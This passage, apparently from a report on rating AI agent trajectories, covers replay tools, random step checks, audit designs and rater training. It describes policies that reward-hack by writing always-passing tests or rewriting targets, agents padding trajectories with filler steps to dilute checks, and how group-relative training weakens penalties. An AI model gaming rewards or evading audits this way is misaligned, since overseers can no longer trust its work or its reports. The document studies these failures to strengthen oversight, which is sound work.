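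It is hard to attribute the gain in consistency to the replay tools, because only the FARPLS group got messages about whether their repeated answers matched, and these messages could have raised consistency on their own. Lyu and colleagues changed several things at once and didn't test them separately. Consistency is also a weak measure of quality, since a rater who always preferred the video with the shorter path would score 100% while ignoring everything else.

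The experiment provides even less evidence about endings, because the clips lasted at most eight seconds and the robot successfully placed the can in every one. Lyu and colleagues also had too few labels to train a reward model, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

### Whether highlights create a new bias

A marked moment is a standout moment that the designer has made. FARPLS picks the feature for each chart by its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations:

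|x − μ| / σ

Here x is the trajectory's value for a feature, μ is the average across the dataset and σ is the standard deviation. The formula identifies unusual features, which may not be the ones that matter. If a trajectory has a slightly high number of collisions (1.2 standard deviations above average) and a very long path (2.5 above), the chart shows path length.

The rule would be more dangerous during training, when most trajectories come from the same policy and share its habits, because a mistake the policy makes every time could go unnoticed. Suppose a software agent skips a safety check in a share p of its trajectories. A trajectory that skips the check is then √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the average. When 5% of trajectories skip it, this distance is 4.4 and the interface will probably highlight the omission. When 90% skip it, the distance is 0.33 and the interface will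 almost certainly highlight something else. The few trajectories that include the check are then 3 standard deviations from the average, so the interface draws attention to the agent's good behaviour as unusual.

Lyu and colleagues didn't measure whether the highlights distorted judgment, but they did ask the FARPLS group about it. Participants mostly disagreed that the extra information was distracting (an average of 2.76 out of 7). On average, they were close to neutral on whether it kept them from observing more details in the videos (3.86), but their answers varied more than on any other question about the extra information. Some people seem to have felt that the charts drew them away from the videos.

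A safer rule is to mark the same types of event in every trajectory, such as each deletion, payment or test run, and to list those types before seeing any trajectories. Distance from the average should be measured against a set of reference trajectories that stays the same when the policy changes. Designers can test whether the marking creates a new bias by planting two equally serious flaws in a trajectory, marking only one and comparing how many points raters take off for each.

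### A timeline of step scores

A protocol can also remind raters of the middle of a trajectory by showing them a chart of its step scores while they decide on an overall rating. The evidence comes from Liersch and McKenzie's experiments with a stranger's discomfort scores, in which bar charts could eliminate duration neglect.

The result depended on the chart's time axis. In the version that worked, the axis always ran to 50 minutes, the length of the longest episode, so a 15-minute episode left most of the chart empty. In a second experiment with 120 students, Liersch and McKenzie ended the axis of some charts where the episode ended, and duration neglect partly returned. They conclude that people judge how much of the chart the bars fill, which amounts to adding up the scores when the axis is fixed and averaging them when it ends with the episode.

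A chart can make raters take more account of length, but many still follow the peak-end rule, judging by the worst moment and the last. Liersch and McKenzie worked out which rule best described each student's ratings. With the fixed axis, 37% mostly added and 34% mostly used the peak and end in the first experiment; in the second, the figures were 33% and 38%. With a plain list, 59% mostly averaged and only 19% used the peak and end.

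Someone who copies the design for AI trajectories also has to decide what the bars measure. In the discomfort charts, more filled area meant a worse episode. If the bars show quality, more filled area looks better, and an agent can fill more of the chart by working longer. The database job from earlier had 40 minutes of work scored 3, 15 minutes scored 5 and 5 minutes scored 9. On a chart two hours wide and 10 points high, the bars fill 240 of 1,200 point-minutes, or 20%. If the agent adds an hour of filler scored 7, they fill 55%. If the bars instead show how far each score falls short of 10, they fill 360 point-minutes for the original hour and 540 with the filler, so the padded trajectory correctly looks worse.

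If the scores on the chart come from an LLM judge, raters may defer to them, and if they come from raters, a formula can already combine them. A timeline is therefore more useful for choosing which parts to replay.

### Playback speed

Slowing a video down makes brief events easier to see, but it may also change how people interpret them. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. Slow motion could make the action seem more intentional than it did at normal speed. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, slow-motion viewers felt that the person had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. An on-screen clock is therefore unlikely to correct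 the bias fully. In *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, Bownds (2016) covers four more experiments with 2,737 people, in which showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Studies of football referees have found mixed evidence on whether experts share the bias. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, slow motion made referees more likely to choose a harsher penalty. But elite officials judged intent about the same in slow motion and at normal speed in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*. That study also suggests that slow motion may help officials tell moderate offences from severe ones.

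None of these people were rating an AI system, but the bias could carry over to questions about care or intent. An agent's two-second deletion may look more deliberate when a rater studies it for a minute. A sensible protocol would let raters slow the video down to establish what happened, then show them that part again at normal speed before they score it. Asking whether the agent made a required check, instead of whether it meant to cause harm, also leaves less room for the bias.

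Long recordings usually need to be sped up instead. The experiments above compared slow motion with normal speed, so they don't show how playback at ten times normal speed affects judgments. *Time and video speed perception* reports that slow motion affects people's estimates of how long the original event lasted. Fast playback might too, which is a reason to test it before relying on raters to notice that an agent wasted time.

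### The cost of watching everything

The extra help in FARPLS took little time because the clips were so short. Across all 115 comparisons, labelling took an average of about 12 seconds per pair with the ordinary display and 16 seconds with FARPLS, an increase of 39%. Sixteen seconds is enough to watch two eight-second clips side by side twice. At that rate, a rater could compare nearly 1,800 pairs in eight hours without breaks. If each recording lasted an hour, watching a pair twice would take two hours, and the rater could compare four pairs in the same eight hours. Playing the recordings at ten times the speed would raise this to 40.

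Agents now take on tasks that would take a person many hours. An agent may finish sooner because it types quickly, but the record can still be long. A record of 300 steps with 200 words each comes to 60,000 words, which takes about four hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the rater needs more time to check the work.

Raters get tired, which makes their judgments less reliable in the later hours than in the earlier ones. Participants in the first FARPLS study complained of boredom after sessions of 6 to 22 minutes, and many in the main study still found the number of pairs overwhelming, even with the improved system. A tired rater is likely to skim, and a rater who skims a four-hour log will probably read the summary at the end most carefully. Requiring raters to view everything could therefore bring back the bias that the replay was supposed to remove.

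For long tasks, full replay is therefore more practical for producing reference scores on a small sample than for labelling every trajectory. Several experts can divide one trajectory between them, take breaks and look up whatever they don't understand. Checking a few steps of many trajectories costs far less, but which method works better for the same budget depends on how rare the faults are and how often raters recognise them.

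## Checking random intermediate steps

If software picks a few steps of each trajectory at random, a checker is as likely to see a careless step in the middle as one at the end, and the policy can't learn where it needs to be careful. Most flawed steps still go unseen, so whether the method works depends on the penalty for the flaws that checkers do find, and on how training turns that penalty into a change in behaviour.

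### The procedure

Olken (2007) used a physical version of this method in *Monitoring Corruption*, a study of Indonesian road building. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places on each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The villagers who built the roads did not hear about the survey until the engineers arrived.

A protocol for AI trajectories has to prevent the agent from predicting or influencing which steps are checked. The software selects the steps after the trajectory is complete, using random numbers that the agent can't read. Checkers shouldn't choose the steps or swap a dull one for another, because they would probably favour the ending and the striking moments.

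The checker needs enough context to judge each step, but providing it can take nearly as much work as a full replay. If ten steps are chosen at random from 100, the latest falls, on average, at about step 92, so a checker who reads everything before each step reads nearly the whole record. The checker has less to read if given only the task, a short factual note on its state at that point, the few preceding steps and any file or message the step relies on. As in prefix-only rating, the checker scores the action before seeing its result.

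The scoring standard should be written down before training starts. Otherwise a checker who has seen a hundred deletions without a backup may come to see them as normal. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), by Wong, Engels and Nanda, contains such a standard for an LLM judge, which scores answers from 0 to 10 on how strongly they show reward hacking. The judge is told to score what an answer does and not to trust the explanations that come with it.

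The standard also has to cover omissions, because a step the agent skipped can't be drawn for checking. If an agent deletes data in step 40 without having made a backup, a checker who looks at that step will see nothing wrong unless the standard requires checking for an earlier backup.

The simplest way to turn the checks into a reward is to average the scores of the drawn steps. Over many draws, this matches the average of all the steps, but a single draw can differ from it. If step scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 10 steps drawn from 100 is typically off by about 0.6 points.

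Rare but serious flaws barely change an average, so the designer can keep the ordinary rating and subtract a fixed penalty whenever a checker finds one. A third option is to fit a reward model to the checked steps and use it to score every step. The chance of a penalty then depends on how well the model detects flaws, not on how many steps people check in each trajectory.

### Which steps to draw

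If m of a trajectory's N steps are flawed and the software draws n steps, all equally likely, the chance of drawing at least one flawed step is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table applies this to ten checks in a trajectory of 100 steps and compares two other ways of drawing them. It assumes that the checker never errs.

| Sampling | Steps drawn | Chance of finding a single flaw | Chance of finding at least one of five flaws |
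|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any ten | 10% | 41.6% |
| Stratified | One from each block of ten | 10% | 41.0% if they lie in five different blocks, 50% if they share one |
| Risk-weighted | Five of the ten riskiest, five of the other 90 | 50% if the step is risky, 5.6% if not | 99.6% if all five are risky, 25.4% if none is |

Uniform sampling can leave long gaps. Nearly one sample in ten includes no steps from a given stretch of 20. Stratified sampling, in which the software draws one step from each block of ten, prevents this. It also works better when flaws cluster, for example because the agent was careless throughout one stage of the job. As with segments, the blocks shouldn't depend on the stages the agent announces.

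Risk-weighted sampling puts more checks on risky actions such as deletions, payments and edits to tests. The protocol has to assess risk from the environment's record, not from the agent's description of what it is doing. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, describes a first round of screening in which automatic detectors look for tampering with the environment or the grading, and for signs such as an unusually high reward after little work.

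That audit covered 4,352 trajectories and confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at the same task. Checking a random tenth of the trajectories would have missed all four about two times in three. But an auditor who found one could then have checked the other attempts at that task, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for follow-up checks.

Risk weighting could teach the policy to be careless on steps that look safe, where a flaw has only a 5.6% chance of discovery in the example above. Every step should therefore have some chance of being checked. If the reward is an average, the software must also correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the five checked risky steps average 4 points and the five checked ordinary ones average 8. Their plain mean is 6, but the trajectory has nine times as many ordinary steps as risky ones, so the right estimate is 0.1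 × 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6.

When a flaw persists after it first appears, such as an agent working from the wrong file, further checks can find where it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes auditing agents that searched for the start of reward hacking across saved versions of a policy. The successful ones sampled widely, found a clean version and a later faulty one, and then narrowed the gap. One that looked at only the first and last versions could tell that hacking existed, but not when it started. Within a trajectory, if step 20 is clean and step 40 is faulty, an evaluator who keeps checking the midpoint of the remaining gap will find the first faulty step in at most five more checks.

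### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a flaw, such as skipping a required check, raises the trajectory's reward by g if nobody catches it and lowers it by L if somebody does. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating changes the reward on average by (1 − q)g − qL. This is negative when

L > g(1 − q)/q

| Situation | q | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw, 10 of 100 steps checked | 10% | 9g |
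| The same, but the checker recognises only 70% of flaws | 7% | 13.3g |
| The same with a perfect checker, but the agent adds 100 filler steps | 5% | 19g |
| Five flaws, 10 of 100 steps checked, perfect checker | 41.6% | 1.4g |

An agent can add filler steps to lower the chance that any given step is checked, because the number of checks is fixed while the agent controls the number of steps. Checking a fixed share of the steps removes this advantage, though padded trajectories then take more work to check. Setting a separate quota for each type of action takes less work, since filler of one type then can't lower the chance that steps of another type are checked.

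In the last row, g is the gain from all five flaws together. If each flaw gains 1 point, the penalty has to exceed about 7 to make all five unprofitable, compared with 9 for a single flaw. With a penalty of 8, cheating five times loses 0.4 points on average, while cheating once gains 0.1. Random checks therefore deter habitual carelessness more easily than a single act, which is a problem when one act can do serious harm, such as deleting a database.

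Raising q takes many checks. A 90% chance of catching at least one of five flaws requires 37, and a 90% chance of catching a single flaw requires 90. However, discovering that a policy has a recurring flaw takes far fewer checks than catching every instance of it. If every trajectory contains one flaw, ten checks in each of 50 trajectories have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. The designer can then repair the environment or add a targeted check, even though most of the flawed trajectories weren't penalised.

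Large penalties make false alarms more harmful. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of good steps, ten checks will flag a flawless trajectory 18% of the time. With a penalty of 9g, flawless trajectories then lose 1.6g on average, and the policy may learn to avoid whatever checkers tend to misread. A second checker should therefore confirm a flaw before the penalty applies.

### What audits do to people's behaviour

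Olken's main experiment tested whether the threat of an audit reduces theft. From 608 villages about to build a road with public money, he randomly selected some, raised their chance of a government audit from about 4% to 100%, and told the villagers beforehand. The engineers' survey measured theft separately, as the gap between what each village claimed to have spent and what the road should have cost.

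In villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of the spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an extra audit. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When smaller works such as culverts were included, the difference was 9.1 percentage points and was statistically significant.

Nearly a fifth of the money disappeared even where an audit was certain, because an audit didn't necessarily lead to punishment. The auditors found fault in 90% of the villages, but most of the faults were procedural, such as missing receipts, and didn't prove theft. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. In the formula above, q is therefore the chance that a check leads to a penalty, which can be much lower than the chance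 of a check.

The audits also seem to have shifted some of the corruption to hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, when only 30% of households had such work. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation but doesn't rule out that officials hired relatives they trusted to work well. A policy might likewise improve only what the written standard covers. Some checks should therefore be open-ended and kept out of the reward, so that the designer can see what the standard misses.

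Olken's audits were certain, so they don't test whether occasional random audits are enough. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, come closer to testing this with an experiment on local governments in Brazil. Raising the yearly risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points cut the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption by about 15 points. They found no such effect on the quality of health services or on compliance with the eligibility rules for cash transfers.

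People can respond to the threat of an audit before anyone catches them. In Olken's study, villages audited during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards. But a policy in training learns from the rewards it receives, so penalties change it only if they occur often enough and carry enough weight in the training updates.

### Random audits while a policy trains

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested random audits on policies in training. An automatic test checked whole answers, with no human judges and no checks of intermediate steps. The results are evidence about trained behaviour (level 4 in the earlier scheme), but only indirect evidence about people checking steps.

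The main experiment used LeetCode programming tasks from Wong, Engels and Nanda. A weak check ran either the task's own tests or a test function supplied in the answer, so the policy could cheat by writing a test that always passed. A strong check ran the real tests. An answer got 3.5 points if the weak check accepted it and 0.5 if it was well formed but failed. If the strong check caught a cheat, the answer got −2.5 points.

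Li and colleagues took a language model with four billion parameters that already cheated in 24% of its answers and trained it for 40 more rounds. The audits covered about a third of the accepted answers, and the designs differed only in how they chose those answers. Each audited design had three runs.

| Accepted answers audited | Share of cheating answers in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
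| A random third, chosen singly | 46–56% |
| A random third, chosen in groups | 36–52% |
| A third, starting with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers | 0–0.2% |
| All | 0% |

A group here is the set of 16 answers that the policy wrote for one task. The design that audited the lowest groups first brought cheating close to zero within about ten rounds. It also used about half as many audits as choosing groups at random, because the audit budget was a share of the accepted answers and fewer answers were accepted once cheating had stopped.

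The random audits were bound to fail according to the deterrence formula. Cheating raised the reward from 0.5 to 3.5, so g was 3, and getting caught lowered it from 0.5 to −2.5, so L was also 3. With q at 0.33, L would have had to exceed 6.1. A larger penalty didn't reliably stop cheating either. In another test, getting caught lowered the reward to −11.5, so L was 12. The audits covered 40% of accepted answers, and at that rate the formula requires L to exceed only 4.5. Random audits of whole groups still failed to suppress cheating in both runs. Audits of single answers succeeded in one run, but in the other, cheating rose again to 13.7%.

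### How comparison within a group weakens a penalty

The larger penalty failed because of how the training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses rewards. It compares each answer with the others in its group and calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A larger penalty lowers the caught answer's reward, but it also increases the standard deviation that the formula divides by.

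In a group with four cheating answers and 12 honest failures, each cheating answer has an advantage of +1.68 if nobody audits the group. If the strong check catches all four, each has an advantage of −1.68, and any penalty that puts them below the honest failures gives almost the same figure. An audit can therefore reverse the push towards cheating, but it can't create a stronger push away from it. With a one-in-three chance of an audit, the average advantage is 2/3 × 1.68 − 1/3 × 1.68 = +0.56, so training still encourages cheating. The method in effect makes L equal to g, so random audits discourage cheating in such groups only if they cover more than half of them.

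Auditing answers one at a time has a different limit. If the audit catches one answer in a group of 16, that answer's advantage can't fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. As the penalty grows, the advantages of the other 15 all approach +0.25, including those of any cheats the audit missed.

The choice of groups to audit matters because an uncaught cheat gains more in some groups than in others. In a group of 16, it has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only accepted answer, 1.68 if it is one of four and 0.56 if it is one of twelve. Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted answers first makes getting caught nearly certain where cheating is rewarded most, so the cheats that go unpunished are mainly those that gain little. In the first five rounds, 55% to 63% of these audits caught a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of audits of random groups.

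This design works only if it audits enough answers and scores caught cheats below honest failures. Cheating persisted at 40% to 45% when a tenth of the accepted answers could be audited, while a fifth was enough. In a variant that audited the eight lowest groups each round and gave caught cheats the same 0.5 points as honest failures, 46% of the late answers were still cheats. When all the accepted answers in a group are cheats, this scoring gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

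### Penalties scaled to the audit rate

Random audits did suppress cheating in a second environment, Countdown-Code, after Li and colleagues rescaled the penalty. In this task, a three-billion-parameter model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it can cheat by rewriting the target. With a fixed penalty, random audits of whole groups left the cheating rate at 50% late in the one run that used them.

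The rescaled version divides the change in a caught answer's reward by the chance of an audit, so that cheating lowers the average reward as much as it would if every answer were audited. With 28% of accepted answers audited, a caught cheating answer received a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8. The training also had to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, for the reason given above. With both changes, late cheating fell below 1% in all three runs, but it stayed at 19% in a run that kept the division.

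On new problems, however, these policies gave 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer correct answers than policies trained with audits of the lowest groups. A second method, which rescales the advantages of whole audited groups after the division, also reduced cheating to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but its accuracy was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower. Policies trained with an audit of every accepted answer came within about two points of the lowest-groups design, so the penalty doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute it to where the audits fell and to the randomness of the corrections, since a few answers received very large corrections while most received none.

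Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, report a case in which auditing a random sample of answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them. Their model had to replace digits according to rules, but the automatic check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. Without audits, the check accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when all of them were audited.

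Moya and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and add a separate correction that pushes the model away from errors caught by audits. The correction is designed so that it doesn't slow the growth in accepted answers. They tested it on a toy task with a model of only half a billion parameters. When Li and colleagues tried an adapted version in Countdown-Code, cheating rose to 65%, so the good result may not extend far beyond the original task.

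Moya and colleagues also give a more general reason for auditing. They prove that if the only feedback comes from a flawed check, even a complete record of the training isn't enough, in general, to tell which accepted answers are wrong. That information has to come from outside the training, for example from a person who looks at the work.

Some developers already audit trajectories during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes regular audits alongside an AI grader. When the grader confirms a case of reward hacking, the software sets that trajectory's reward to zero before calculating the group's statistics. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training, but this figure excludes cases the grader missed, and there was no comparison run without the grader.

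### From whole answers to single steps

The problem with group comparisons would also affect human checks of steps, because GRPO handles a penalty the same way whether it comes from an automatic test or from a person who noticed a skipped check in step 40. Before paying for step checks, a designer using this kind of training should calculate how much of the penalty remains after the division.

The rule for choosing groups is harder to apply to human ratings, because they don't divide trajectories into accepted and rejected ones. The nearest equivalent would be to check more steps in trajectories that raters scored far above other attempts at the same task. Li and colleagues didn't test this. They also assumed that the strong check was always right, but all human checkers make mistakes.

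One of their findings does support checking steps. By the end of training with random group audits, 84% to 95% of the answers in the LeetCode experiment included their own test function, though only 36% to 52% counted as cheating. Most of the others solved the problem correctly, so the strong check passed them and training kept rewarding the test functions. A person checking the step where the policy wrote that function could have objected whether or not the answer was right.

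The habit did more damage on harder problems. On problems they hadn't trained on, the policies supplied their own tests 99% of the time in the easiest third and 94% in the hardest, but the share of answers that passed only because of those tests rose from 2% to 32%.

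## Training raters and wording the question

Random checks deter a policy only if the checkers recognise flaws, and a rater who watches a full replay can still judge it by its ending. A designer may therefore need to improve raters' judgment as well as the material they see. The designer can try warning raters about a bias, teaching them a common standard, having them take notes as they watch, or changing the question they answer. Psychologists have studied the first three methods mainly in people who rate employees, often by comparing their ratings with those of experts, so most of the evidence concerns human labels (levels 1 and 2 in the earlier scheme), not trained policies.

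### Warning raters about a bias

In rater error training, an instructor describes common mistakes, such as recency bias and halo (letting one general impression set every score), and explains how to avoid them. According to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019), several studies found that the training reduces these errors, but it can also make ratings less accurate.

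Both can happen at once because researchers often take similar scores on different aspects of a job as a sign of halo. A rater who has learned this may spread the scores apart even for an employee who does everything well. A rater warned about endings could similarly mark down an agent whose good ending resulted from good work throughout.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested several kinds of training on 85 psychology students and then on 42 employees. The students who learned about rating errors did better on a quiz about biases. But the group that received every kind of training came closest to the experts' ratings of an office worker filmed over five working days. The student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, and people signed up according to when they were free, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, knowing about a bias doesn't seem to be enough to avoid it. In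 the bypass experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, people who said that results shouldn't count also let them count anyway.

### Teaching a common standard

Frame-of-reference training gives raters a shared idea of what good and bad work looks like. *Teaching raters to see* describes the usual steps: the trainer shows examples of different levels of performance, raters score practice cases, and the trainer then tells them how their scores differed from the standard and discusses their reasoning.

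For the agent that moves customer records, the standard might cover how accurately it copies them, how well it checks before each irreversible action and how honest its final report is. Experts would score a set of trajectories on each of these, and raters would practise on the same set. If a rater gave 8 for checking where the experts gave 3, the trainer would point to the step where the agent deleted the old records without testing the new ones.

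To reduce the influence of endings, the practice set should include many trajectories with a careless middle and a polished ending, and many with the reverse. If the ending were as good as the rest of the work in eight of ten practice trajectories, a rater who looked only at endings would score those eight about right and learn little from the feedback.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the early research on rater training. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report its estimate for frame-of-reference training as d = 0.83, meaning trained raters were on average 0.83 standard deviations more accurate than untrained ones. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with over four times as many studies,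 so its lower estimate of 0.50 is probably the better guide. By that estimate, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters.

Roch and colleagues found that differential accuracy was one of the two kinds of accuracy that training improved most. It measures how well a rater's ordering of people on each aspect of the job matches the experts' ordering. This is encouraging for RLHF, because a reward model fitted to comparisons learns from which trajectory a rater puts first.

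The training appears to work by changing what raters think good performance is. *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994) found more accurate ratings after training in an experiment with 174 people. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman and Rentsch, 2009) found that trained raters' ideas of performance were closer to the reference standard than those of a control group, and that raters whose ideas were closer to the standard gave more accurate ratings. But training that works this way would also pass on any bias in the standard. If the experts overweight endings when they score the practice cases, raters will learn to do the same, and their agreement with the experts will look like success. The experts should therefore score the practice cases step by step.

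Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of doctors who rated trainees. Rater training had a positive effect in four of the ten studies of skills such as taking a patient's history, and in none of the four studies of technical skills such as tying surgical knots. Many of these studies were too small to detect a modest effect, and most didn't measure accuracy. In one study, an hour of training made doctors more accurate when they used a checklist to score videos. In another, 47 surgeons either watched a frame-of-reference video or had no training, and the trained group didn't agree with one another significantly more than the untrained group did.

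There is little evidence on how long the gains from training last. In the one study that Vergis and colleagues consider high quality, doctors agreed more after a four-day workshop, and the improvement lasted for eight months. That is long enough for many labelling projects, but raters who agree can still be wrong, and few designers can train raters for four days. Rosset and colleagues' annotators practised on ten trajectories and still agreed only modestly about process. Designers can check whether the gains fade by adding trajectories with known scores to the raters' ordinary work.

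*The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills* reports that medical assessors' criteria can depend heavily on first impressions and often reflect their own recent experiences, and that training reduces such problems but doesn't eliminate them.

### Taking notes while watching

Behavioural observation training teaches raters to record particular actions before they form an overall judgment. Someone rating the database agent might count how often it compared a copied record with the original. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that Woehr and Huffcutt's analysis found effects of 0.77 on rating accuracy and 0.49 on observation accuracy, but few studies have examined this kind of training.

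In the newer experiments by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, people identified which events had happened in a short film more accurately each time they took the test, whatever training they had received. Familiarity with the test could explain this. A designer who tests raters before and after training therefore needs an untrained group that takes the same tests.

A diary is a simple way to make people record what they see. In *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels* (1996), a master's thesis, 72 students on a university course were randomly divided into three groups. One group wrote down one good and one bad thing about the professor's teaching every day, another rated his teaching every week, and a control group rated the textbook every week. The professor was chosen for his reputation as an excellent teacher, so high ratings from the diary-keepers could reflect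 either accuracy or generosity.

That diary would work badly for AI trajectories, because one good and one bad note per stage would make a careful agent and a careless one look alike. Asking raters for notes every ten steps, with no quota and with "nothing to report" allowed, avoids this problem. It also gives them a record of the middle to consult before scoring the whole trajectory. Continuous rating reduced the influence of endings in Ariely and Zauberman's experiments, and notes might do the same. However, raters choose what to write down, so a striking moment may take up much of the notes.

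### Teaching raters how to add up the steps

None of this research trained people to give each step appropriate weight. The closest evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who tried to make people's choices follow a particular formula. The two main formulas were partial return, which counts a point the same wherever it falls in a segment, and regret, which counts only the points lost through poor decisions.

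Participants first learned the points in the driving game described earlier, in which hitting a sheep also costs 50 points and ends the game. They then compared up to 50 pairs of short clips each. The three main experiments tried different ways to influence their choices:

- **Showing the number.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, but nobody told the raters to use it. This only tests whether influence is possible, because a designer who could calculate these numbers wouldn't need raters.
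- **Teaching the rule.** Raters learned to calculate the number themselves. They labelled six practice pairs as they liked, then learned the rule from a worked example and labelled 12 more with feedback. Halfway through those 12, they were told what not to do, such as choosing a van because it might score more later.
- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

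Of two follow-up experiments, one tested the teaching in a new game and the other tested the rewording in a game that involved chance. The table shows how many choices fitted the intended rule, and how the rewards learned from the choices compared with those learned from the control group's choices.

| Method | Intended rule | Raters (influenced / control) | Fit in control group | Fit in influenced group | Learned reward |
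|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
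| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Rewording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Teaching either rule moved the labels towards it. The shift was larger for partial return, partly because people's choices already fitted regret fairly well. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the regret group averaged 6.3 out of 7 and the partial-return group 4.2. So people can learn to apply a rule they only partly agree with, which is useful to a designer who wants them to resist their first impression. Judging by what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid, teaching added only about a quarter of an hour, bringing the session to about half an hour.

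Three features of the teaching experiment make its results less certain. The trained groups also answered a reworded question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the effect of the lessons can't be separated from the effect of the wording. The significance tests treated nearly 500 choices as independent, although they came from ten people per group. The researchers also discarded data from people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended in a crash. This removed 9 of the 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

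### Why better-fitting labels gave a worse reward

To test the learned rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a program calculate the best way to drive according to each reward, then scored that driving with the game's true points. They counted how often it came close to the best possible score. The rewards learned from the partial-return group's labels did poorly, although those labels fitted the formula much better than the control group's did. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards.

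Their explanation is that the clips were too similar in length. If two clips each last three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises both totals by 6. The model then predicts the same choice as before, so the error can't be detected from the labels. But the extra points change the best way to drive. If the true reward for each move is −1, the altered reward is +1, and the van gets the highest total by driving around forever without reaching the goal.

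A clip that ends early solves this problem. If one van reaches the goal after two moves while the other is still driving after three, the extra points add 4 to the first van's total and 6 to the second's, so the predicted choice can change and the raters' labels can correct the error. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs in which one van reached the goal early, with labels calculated from the true points, the learned rewards produced near-optimal driving more often. The choice of clips therefore explains at least part of the failure. Designers who ask raters to compare clips of equal length face the same problem, however well trained the raters are.

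### Carrying the lesson to a new task

Raters will seldom practise on exactly the task they later judge. In the follow-up experiment, participants learned a rule in the driving game and then judged a spaceship flying to Earth, a task with different point values. The partial-return training carried over to the new task, but the regret training did not change the labels.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Raters in the regret group found it harder to concentrate than those in the partial-return group, but they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7. They were also less confident that they could work out the number. Another explanation is that the control group's choices already fitted regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The rewards learned from the regret group's labels were still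 better than those learned from the control group's, even though the regret group's labels fitted regret no better. With ten raters in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes no extra effort, but it had less effect than teaching raters did. Asking about immediate outcomes raised the fit with partial return by about 10 percentage points, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect on the fit with regret. Both wordings led to better learned rewards.

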